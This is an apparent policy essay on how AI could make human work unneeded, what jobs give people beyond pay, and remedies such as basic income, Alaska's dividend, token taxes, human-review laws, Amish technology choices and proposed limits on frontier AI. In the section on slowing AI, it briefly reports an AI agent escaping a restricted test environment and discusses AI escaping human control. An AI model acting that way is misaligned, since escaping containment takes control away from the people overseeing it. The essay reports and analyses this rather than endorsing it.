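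The unemployed villagers of Marienthal had all day to themselves and lost track of time. In his summary of the study, the psychologist Oscar Oeser reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people were usually late even for meals. Children phrased their Christmas wishes as things they would like if they were able to wish. According to the introduction to the English edition of *Marienthal* (2017), a main thesis of the book is that long unemployment makes people too apathetic to use even the few opportunities they have left.

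Poverty explained some of this. The families the researchers judged unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while the apathetic ones had about 19. But women who had worked at the mill often wanted to go back for reasons besides money, even though housework still filled their days and the mill had left them exhausted.

Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, later proposed that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status and regular activity. A job provides these even to people who take it only for the pay. *The need for work* tested her account with a representative sample of 998 Germans. Employed people, including unskilled manual workers, reported more of everything on her list than students, homemakers and retired people did, except for status, on which there was no significant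 difference.

Jahoda's account applies only partly to a society where few people work, because unemployed people today are usually short of money and live among people who expect them to find a job. Without that expectation, some of the misery of unemployment might disappear. German researchers found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, though their days hardly changed. An earlier British study found that unemployment hurt people less where more of their neighbours were unemployed.

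The other items on Jahoda's list would not return just because nobody had a job. Retired people often do well with less structure and contact, but most have decades of work behind them and a pension they feel they have earned. Winners of large lottery prizes in Sweden were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but most of them kept working. Neither group shows what would happen to people who had never had a job and didn't expect one. Clubs, sports and schools could give them a routine and company, but a common purpose would be harder to supply if machines could achieve every goal better than people could.

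### Rich but not needed

In her 2026 essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" the journalist Kelsey Piper imagines economic output growing a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, yet with "not all that much that most of us can look forward to" (quoted in Hanania 2026, *Humans Were Never in Control*). She thinks people should be able to use powerful AI to build a world they are eager to live in.

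Many Americans seem to share her lack of enthusiasm. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults. A world without work appealed to 20% of them, while 65% rejected it and the rest were unsure. These answers are weak evidence of how people would feel if they lived in that world. Some respondents may have imagined being unemployed in today's economy, with bills to pay. But the poll is evidence against the claim that people simply want a world without work.

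People may partly fear that they will no longer be needed. Restrepo's model predicts that workers as a group will be richer, but he notes that work has also given people recognition for improving other people's lives. Marx thought this recognition was essential to a good life, according to Jacobin's interview with the Marx scholar Jan Kandiyali, *Marx Believed Meaningful Work Was Central to the Good Life* (2026).

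Wanting to be needed can be selfish, however. A cancer doctor may find her whole purpose in treating patients, but she would be a bad doctor if she wanted cancer to continue so that she could treat it. If a machine can cure people she can't, her loss of purpose is no reason to delay their treatment.

The efficiency argument for replacing people with machines is much weaker when nobody suffers from having a person do the work. If a village's residents cook for its summer fair, the food may be worse than a machine's, but nobody goes hungry and the cooks know that their neighbours are relying on them. An accountant who counts the hours would record the cooking as a cost, but if the cooks were volunteers, most economists would also count their enjoyment as a benefit. The loss is easier to miss when a catering firm replaces the cooks to save money, because no price reflects how much they liked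 being relied on.

People can also matter to each other without being the best at anything. A father may read to his daughter less well than a machine would, but she wants him to do it. Such relationships would exist even in a society that needed nobody's labour. They substantially answer the fear of a pointless life, though less completely for people without family or close friends.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to judging people by how well they perform tasks that machines can also do. Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks calling such systems "superhuman" obscures what people value about being human.

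A council might pay for a care worker to spend 30 minutes helping an old man wash and dress. If a robot can do it in 10, the council will record a gain of 20 minutes. But talking with the care worker may have been the best part of the visit for him. The council's measure leaves this out because nobody defined conversation as part of the task.

Vallor's description of AI as a tool that "can only calculate" understates what the systems of late 2026 can do, and nobody can yet be sure whether machines have experiences. Her objection to measuring people by efficiency doesn't depend on either question. But it can't protect anyone's job, because a customer who thinks a translator has infinite moral worth can still use a cheaper machine.

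People may also lose their reasons for learning a skill. Zhou describes a friend who had never played *Pokémon Blue* competitively, but who held the world record for completing it with software tools after a couple of days of giving instructions to Claude. The record was no longer evidence that its holder had mastered the game. Chess suggests that this need not ruin a pastime, since more people play it now than before computers became unbeatable. Players ban computer help and compete with each other. That works because they enjoy playing, but it would do little for someone who learned to translate so that other people could read books they otherwise couldn't.

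### Good lives without work

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only about three hours a day. He welcomed this future and thought it would leave people free to live well, but he did not think everyone would do so. He dreaded how hard ordinary people would find it to change their habits.

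Keynes's biographer Skidelsky (2024) writes in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* that average income in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, much as Keynes expected, but the full-time working week has shortened only from about 50 hours to 40. Among the reasons Skidelsky gives are that people want what their neighbours have, that jobs give them an identity, and that nothing guarantees everyone a share of the gains. The first two suggest that people have often chosen work over leisure, but the third means that some have had no choice, so Keynes's prediction of shorter hours hasn't had a fair test.

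The Irish philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers control much of their staff's lives, jobs are often insecure, and work takes up time and attention even after people get home. People who mourn the loss of jobs may overlook that a job can itself be a form of domination.

Danaher accepts that automation threatens more than jobs, because it could break the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He argues that people could find meaning in games, very broadly defined. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A mountaineer could take a helicopter to the summit, but chooses to climb. The danger is real, the skill is hers, and her friendship with the other climbers is as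 genuine as any at work. She really is doing what she thinks she is doing, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine.

This is a persuasive account of how individuals could live well without jobs, but it gives less reason to expect that most people would. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Collier (2026) looks for evidence in the courts of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, where aristocrats had money and did not work for pay. The duc de Saint-Simon had access to the arts and entertainments of Versailles, but spent much of his life on disputes over rank, including whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes.

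Courtiers were unusual among rich people because their position depended on the king's favour. Depending on one powerful patron may have done more than idleness to make them obsessed with rank. Some other people with private incomes became scientists, such as Henry Cavendish, who discovered hydrogen. Versailles may therefore be a better warning about the imaginary town, where everyone depends on one company, than about leisure in general. If the company gave bigger houses to residents it liked, residents might become obsessed with rank too.

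In *Blahtopias*, Brennan (2026) worries about comfortable but dull futures in which people spend their days on petty status contests or addictive videos. Brennan's friends reply that they would learn quantum physics, go hiking or put on Greek plays instead. Brennan answers that these friends are unusually curious and determined, and that most people need some help from society to find worthwhile things to do. One of Brennan's early readers adds that children who grew up with such entertainment might never learn that there was an alternative.

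Brennan recognises the danger of assuming that one's own tastes are good for everyone. People who like watching videos all day may be right about what suits them. But a society can make other pursuits easier without forbidding anyone to watch videos, as it already does with parks and libraries.

### Were people ever in control?

Hanania replies to Piper in his essay's title that humans were never in control, and he tells people to stop "demanding the impossible". History offers him some support. No weaver chose the power loom, and most people who ever lived were farmers at the mercy of the weather and their landlords. If people have never chosen the kind of society they live in, Piper seems to expect more of AI than anyone has expected of any other technology.

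People have often been able to change what a technology did to them. Textile workers could not stop the spread of factories, but they and their allies campaigned for years until, in 1847, Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours. Employers still needed these workers. The mills kept their machines but ran them under different rules, which counts against Ellul's view that efficient methods left people no real choice. People have had only partial control over technology, but they could still lose it. Even if they had never had any, that would be a poor argument against wanting it, just as it would have been a poor argument against women wanting the vote in 1850, when hardly any woman in the world had it.

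People in a much larger economy could afford what Piper hopes for. If the economy became a hundred times as large, they could give up half its output to keep the work and decisions they cared about, and it would still be fifty times as large as today's. The obstacle would be competition from rivals that gave up nothing.

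## Ways of keeping people's leverage, and where each is weak

A parliament that votes to pay everyone $2,000 a month can later vote to stop. Workers could resist the cut by striking, but people whose work nobody needs might be unable to. Remedies for irrelevance differ in which loss they address (income, leverage, skill or self-government), who must agree to them, and whether they would last once people have little bargaining power.

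| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Who must agree | What it would depend on later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Income | A legislature | Later legislatures going on paying |
| Public wealth fund | Income | Voters or a legislature | A constitution that rulers obey |
| Tax on AI use | Government revenue | A legislature and its trading partners | People remaining the main customers |
| Decisions reserved for people | Self-government | Legislatures, and rival states for weapons | Officials who can still disagree with a machine |
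| Community choice of technology | Skill and mutual need | Nearly every member | Tolerant outsiders |
| Limits on AI | Time to act on any of the losses | AI companies and rival states | Enforcement |
| AI that strengthens ability | Skill | Developers and buyers | People still wanting to learn |

### An income without a job

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In the United States, $1,000 a month for each adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the economy's output. In a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than 2,000 others who received $50 a month. Critics often object that people would stop working, but even a large reduction would matter little if machines did the work.

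The payment could give people more leverage while employers still need them. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that people with an unconditional income can turn down bad jobs, and strikers could hold out longer. Once nobody needs their work, people would depend on the government's willingness to pay. The trial can't show how long that willingness would last, because it had a fixed end date.

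Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. A separate law set a formula for the dividend. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the earnings to pay for government, 83% said no.

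Oil prices fell by more than half after 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled that the veto was legal, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full amount, but legislators kept setting lower amounts.

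The Alaska governor's office announced in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) that nearly 600,000 residents would each receive $1,000 that year, plus $200 for energy costs. The $1,000 dividends total about $600 million. The Permanent Fund's yearly transfer to the state is $3.8 billion, more than six times as much, and makes up about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they like, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

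Keithley (2026) objects in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts poorer families most. The richest fifth of American households receive about $10,200 a year from investments and property, while the middle fifth receive about $1,300. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 per person would take 10% of a family of four's income if they earn $40,000 and 1% if they earn $400,000. But poorer families also use state-funded schools and clinics, so the overall effect depends on what the state does with the money.

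Alaska's experience is somewhat encouraging. The state has had no personal income tax since 1980, so it hardly depends on its residents' wages, yet it still pays them a dividend. It has kept to the constitutional rule but not to the formula in ordinary law, which suggests that a country that wants a lasting dividend should put the payment itself in its constitution. But Alaska still needs residents to staff its schools, police and oil fields, and federal law protects their right to vote.

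The dividend is also far too small to live on. *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) quotes a financial adviser who suggests dividing it equally between spending, saving and splurging, which is advice for people with another income. Alaska normally draws 5% of the fund each year. At that rate, paying 600,000 people $24,000 a year would take a fund of $288 billion, and Alaska's is worth $91.9 billion.

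### Would owning the machines be enough?

AI could make such funds much bigger, and some people hope humanity could live off its shares in the machines. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). Like Duvenaud, he points to the aristocrats, who he says lost power to people who knew how to build and run the new industries. He argues that capital needs someone to decide what to build, what to sell and whom to trust. If AI makes these decisions much better than people can, owners will leave them to AI, and the owners' control will become a formality.

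Suppose people own 90% of the world's wealth, and AI-run organisations that no person controls own the other 10%. People's wealth grows by 20% a year, and the organisations' wealth by 30% because they reinvest more and choose better investments. After 50 years people are about 9,100 times richer, but they own only 14% of the total. They could live in luxury for as long as the organisations respected their property and didn't outbid them for land and energy, but they would have little power to make the organisations do either.

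This result depends on the difference in growth rates. Today, a saver who knows nothing about business can do about as well as the market by buying a fund that holds shares in every large company. If people could do the same in an AI economy, their share would not shrink just because they were bad at investing. This would work only if the fastest-growing organisations sold shares to the public and paid out profits honestly, and if courts could make them do so. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that ownership gives people control than against the idea that it could give them an income.

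People can also sell what they own. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many soon sold them cheaply, and a small number of people ended up owning much of the country's industry. A public fund whose shares can't be sold avoids this problem, but whoever runs the government then controls everyone's share.

### A tax on tokens

AI companies usually bill by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to the bill. The AI company would pay the tax to the country where the customer is, even if the computers were elsewhere, so countries without AI companies would get some of the money. The cloud companies that run the computers would check the number of tokens.

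For workers, the proposal's biggest gap is that businesses replacing them with AI would apparently not pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues would charge it only to final customers, because they don't want to discourage businesses from investing in AI. A family that used a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay it, but an accounting firm that replaced its juniors with AI apparently would not, even though Irwin and colleagues think governments will need new revenue because AI will replace workers. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. They suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms, but many countries would have to agree to it.

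Falling prices are another problem for a token tax. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing because better software can produce the same text with half the computing. But a percentage tax also raises half as much per token if the company halves its price. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates for a given level of ability, people would have to use 13 times as much AI to keep tax revenue steady. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would become a growing share of the price as prices fell, especially for the cheapest services.

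Other countries may force a government to drop the tax. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone, as the European Union did when it passed its data and AI laws.

They also want governments to act before those governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. A token tax would preserve one such reason, because the government would need people as customers for AI. But people living on a basic income would still cost the government far more than they brought in. Even if they spent all of it on AI at a 10% tax, the government would get back at most about $91 of every $1,000 it paid them.

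### Decisions reserved for people

Some laws protect people's role in decisions directly. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that the law authorises, that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the last two cases, people can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a bank can't always avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the score implies.

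The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, overrule them and stop them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Britain kept the EU's data rules when it left, then loosened them in 2025 to let companies automate many more decisions, although people can still ask for a human review afterwards. Governments have been willing to postpone or relax these protections even while they still need people's work and votes.

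A right to human review also does little good if the reviewers approve everything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In an earlier experiment, he and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants who saw an algorithm's predictions did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't tell when the algorithm was likely to be wrong, and its predictions influenced them differently depending on whether the defendant was black or white.

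Green worries that a useless review does harm, because officials can use it to justify a bad system and then blame the reviewer for its mistakes. He would require agencies, before they use a system, to show evidence that it suits its purpose and that people can oversee it effectively.

Professionals sometimes do better than the people in Green's experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls about possible child neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. A fault made the software show wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information, including what the caller had said. A reviewer who has only the machine's summary and must handle 200 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes,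 is unlikely to do as well.

A country can also reserve entire public offices for people. The preamble to the AI Act says AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. Human judges and police officers would also keep some of the power that soldiers in Petrograd used when they refused orders. Reserving these posts costs less than reserving ordinary jobs because courts, unlike accounting firms, don't lose business to faster competitors abroad.

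Armies compete, so reserving military decisions for people takes agreement between rivals. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side had its own reasons to want this, and neither has a way to check that the other complies. Such an agreement would also give people little real control if a president had three minutes to approve a machine's advice and no other source of information.

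### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, decide together which technologies to accept. Each congregation of some 20 to 40 families has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. Often someone tries a device first, and the church leaders watch how it affects families and neighbours. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports that a bishop may let a man try something new if he agrees to give it up should the church decide against it.

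Amish rules on technology look inconsistent to outsiders. Many congregations forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver, because a family with its own car could easily live far from its neighbours. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, church leaders banned telephones from homes around 1910, partly because of gossip. Families later shared telephones in small sheds, where they could call a doctor but were less likely to chat instead of visiting. Farmers may use an engine to power machinery at the barn but still use horses to pull equipment in the fields.

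The Amish also generally refuse commercial insurance, because they think the church should help members who lose a barn or fall ill. An insurance payment might rebuild the barn with less trouble, but then the neighbours wouldn't need to come. Of all the remedies, this one most directly protects people's need for each other. It also preserves skills. Within each congregation, it avoids the problem the accounting firms had, because members agree on a rule and can see who breaks it.

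Members give up some personal autonomy for this. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Most choose to be baptized as young adults, but relatives may stop eating with those who later break the rules and don't repent. Someone who wants to leave has little formal education and may lose most of her friends. If consent requires real alternatives, hers is weaker than it first appears.

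The Amish also depend on a society that makes different choices. They use hospitals and hire drivers, and as farmland became more expensive, many of them opened workshops that sell furniture and sheds to outsiders. Congress exempted them from Social Security, the federal pension system, in 1965. They have no army and depend on a much stronger government that tolerates them. A whole country could not rely on such protection. Millions of strangers would also find it harder to agree than 30 families who see each other every week.

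Other institutions could still copy the trial period. A school could use essay-marking software for a year while its teachers marked a third of the essays themselves, then let parents and teachers vote on whether to keep the software. The vote would give them a real choice because the teachers could still mark all the essays if the software were dropped.

### Slowing AI down

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals to limit AI. OpenAI argued that people must keep control of the future, and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI added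 that it had paused training its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if companies can revise the limit themselves, but a limit that an independent body had to approve could rise over time and still hold companies back.

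OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) warns that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total error of 13 units. One divides the sentence into 13 tokens and scores 1.0 per token, while the other divides it into 20 and scores 0.65. A rule that stops models scoring below 0.7 would stop only the second. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy.

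Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader of Manheim's post, raised objections that are harder to answer. A company could make its score look worse without losing any abilities it cared about. The score also describes a model after its initial training, but later training can make the model much more capable. And researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, so AI could improve very suddenly once someone ignored the limit. He would rather cap computing power.

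Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and proposes legislation instead. Parekh summarises its five parts:

- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally, not just when they release it.
- The government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its training.
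- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed a set level of ability could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to pressure on companies from investors and competitors.

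Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six of the shorter, 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The longer waits would add 360 to 540 days by the same calculation. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei would reply that the others would continue without it, perhaps with less care. His plan makes more sense as a first step towards a binding rule than as protection in itself.

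That rule would need the support of people who haven't given it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 to be more open to regulation, but the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

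Limits on superintelligence would also leave much of the threat to people's leverage in place. An AI that matched an average accountant at a tenth of the cost would be far below any such limit and could still replace most accountants. Slower progress would help people mainly by giving them time to set up a fund, train new experts or amend a constitution while governments still needed their cooperation. But people could waste that time, and a government that came to depend on AI companies for revenue would have a growing reason to relax the limits.

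### AI that adds to what people can do

OpenAI describes its aim as giving people more power instead of replacing them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicts that AI will give people more capability and agency. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises to help people pursue their own goals and to spread power widely, and OpenAI's *Introducing AI futures* says that individuals need control over almost every aspect of the tools they use. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI also sells AI to employers who want to spend less on staff.

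The Turkish students who received hints instead of answers did no better in the exam than those without AI, but some evidence suggests that AI can improve people's skills at work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond report that among more than 5,000 customer service workers, those whose software suggested replies resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. During software outages, workers who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

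A tool can protect people's skills and still reduce their leverage. The same software was trained on the best workers' conversations and passed their methods on to beginners, which made the best workers easier for their employer to replace. They gained little from the software and received no extra pay for their contribution to it.

Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that developers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. Workers are still needed when a machine extends their abilities, so they can bargain for a share of the gains, but they lose that power when it imitates them. He partly blames American tax law for the focus on imitation, because it taxes wages more heavily than capital. Suppose a worker and a machine each cost a firm $50,000 before tax and do the same job. If the tax is 25% on the worker and 5% on the machine, the firm saves $10,000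 by choosing the machine, though society gains nothing. A legislature could remove this advantage by taxing both equally, without deciding which inventions are good, but equal taxes wouldn't save the worker's job if the machine's price fell to $5,000.

A partnership between people and machines can be temporary, as it was in chess. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at deciding when to trust which program. Within about a decade, programs were so strong that a human partner added little. The same could happen to an accountant who works with AI, although her clients may want someone they can hold responsible.

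A skill may still be worth learning after it has lost its market value. Citizens who can read a budget can tell when a minister, or a machine that advises him, has hidden a cut in their dividend. Schools could teach this even if no employer wanted it, but someone would have to pay the teachers.
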